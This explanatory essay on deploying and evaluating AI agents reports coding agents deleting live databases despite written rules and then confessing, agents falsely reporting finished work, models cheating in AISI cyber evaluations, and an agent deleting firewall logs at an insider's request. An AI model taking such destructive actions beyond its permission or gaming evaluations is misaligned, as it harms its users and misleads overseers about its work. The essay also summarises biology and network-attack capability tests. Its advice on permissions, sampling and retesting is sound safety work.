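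Afterwards the agent listed what it had done wrong, including "I guessed instead of verifying." The part of its statement that Gizmodo reproduces also shows a weakness in the written rule. The rule banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them, but deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent said the deletion was far worse than what the rule named, but it drew that conclusion only after acting.

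These confessions show that both agents could recite the relevant rule and say how they had broken it, but not why they broke it. A model asked to explain a deletion writes a plausible explanation from the text in its context, which includes the rules and the user's angry messages, so the Replit agent's statement that it "panicked" is no evidence of panic. Most of what is known about the two cases comes from the people who suffered the damage, and two incidents can't show how often agents break rules they can recite.

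In both cases, a technical limit could have worked even if the agent ignored its instructions. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and working on a planning-only mode for the agent. At PocketOS, an access key that couldn't delete live data would have stopped the agent. An instruction only makes a mistake less likely, but an agent that lacks the necessary permission can't make the mistake unless it finds another key.

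Security agencies give the same advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible and never broad or unrestricted access. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs security updates can write to any file. An insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the insider had no authority to order that.

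The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is stricter than the cost rule, which would allow a risky task if a good check came before every irreversible action. Their caution makes sense for critical infrastructure, where attackers look for weaknesses and a single failure can affect many people. It suits a small firm less well if the firm's agent only edits a website it can restore in a minute. According to the law news service Mondaq, the agencies themselves recommend starting with lower-risk tasks and giving agents more autonomy as controls improve.

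Limits should cover an agent's total activity as well as each action. An agent that may refund up to $50 at a time can still lose $50,000 in a thousand refunds. A cap on the daily total prevents this, and a cap on the number of steps limits how much small errors can add up. If the right order of steps is known, software can also enforce it.

Many companies had already set such limits by 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams that had put agents into use. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68 percent of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74 percent depended mainly on human evaluation. Reliability was the developers' biggest problem. The survey predates the strongest current models, so companies may have loosened these limits since then.

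### Acting alone

An agent that works without a reviewer has to succeed almost every time, and the company can't count on it to flag the cases it will get wrong. Inconsistency, overconfidence and false reports of finished work do the most harm in this setting. The trial of about 300 cases also matters most here, because no later check will make up for a wrong decision.

Even an agent that passes will make mistakes. If the wholesaler's agent handles 1,000 orders a month and gets 1 percent wrong, the ten wrong orders cost the company $20,000 a month. Under the cost rule, checking all 1,000 would cost more than the losses it prevents. The company can reasonably accept those losses, as long as it has compared them with what its employees' mistakes would cost.

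The company should still review a random sample of orders, because the failure rate can change. A big customer may adopt a new order form, or the model's developer may update the model. Suppose the company reviews 50 orders a month for $1,500. If the failure rate has risen to 10 percent, the sample has a 0.5 percent chance of containing no errors. If it has risen to 3 percent, the chance is 22 percent, so a small increase can go unnoticed for some time. A program that checks the sales system after every run can catch some failures at almost no cost, such as an order that the agent reported as entered but is missing from the system.

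The company also needs a way to stop the agent and undo its recent work. How much it can undo limits the damage the agent can do between inspections. It usually makes sense to require approval for actions that nobody can reverse and let the agent do the rest alone.

### When the question is whether a model is dangerous

Developers and governments also have to judge abilities that they don't want people to use, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. With these abilities, underrating a model is a more serious mistake than overrating it. A model can also be dangerous without succeeding every time, because an attacker who can try again may need only one success.

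Knowledge tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is in practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of biology tasks. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, which outscored experts on some written biology tests. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent would complete them with models and 12 percent without.

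This trial measured what people do with a model's knowledge, so its results reflect users' difficulties as well as the model's. The models often got specific details wrong, and beginners couldn't always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hands-on skills are easier to learn by watching.

The lack of a significant difference does not rule out an effect, because so few people finished that the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since users are gaining experience and models and tools are improving.

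AISI's network tests show how quickly such a result can become outdated. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The institute then spent five months building a much harder network with no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

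Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The institute's head wrote that it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer." By the same calculation as for the wholesaler's trial, 12 successes in 12 runs support a success rate of at least 78 percent. A 78 percent success rate is far too low to trust an agent with a company's orders, but an attacker that succeeds that often is a serious concern for anyone defending a network.

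The tests had limits. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody defended the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also scored only what the models did, without asking them to explain an attack, so the results show that the models got better at carrying out attacks but not how far that ability had lagged behind their knowledge.

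While it was still testing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model, and it expanded the testing of its safeguards and security. It reserves that rating for models that can, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. A developer should assume that a dangerous ability may be present until tests give good reason to think otherwise. The burden of proof is reversed for ordinary work, so the wholesaler should keep its employee until a trial shows that the agent is reliable.

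Such tests need repeating with every important new model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate for tasks completed with 80 percent reliability to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the tasks models could complete would become almost six times as long between annual tests.

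Retesting may also be necessary even when the model hasn't changed. AISI found that giving agents more computing power changed which tasks they could complete, so a model that fails with little computing power might succeed with more. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model succeeded before they count the success.

The wholesaler should also repeat its trial before switching to a newer model, because a newer model isn't always better at a particular job. On the ThinkingBox office tasks, for example, GPT-6 Astra had a lower average than the older GPT-5.4. If the company has kept its 300 emails and the correct orders, it can run the new model on them. It should add recent emails each time and replace any that it has used to revise its instructions.
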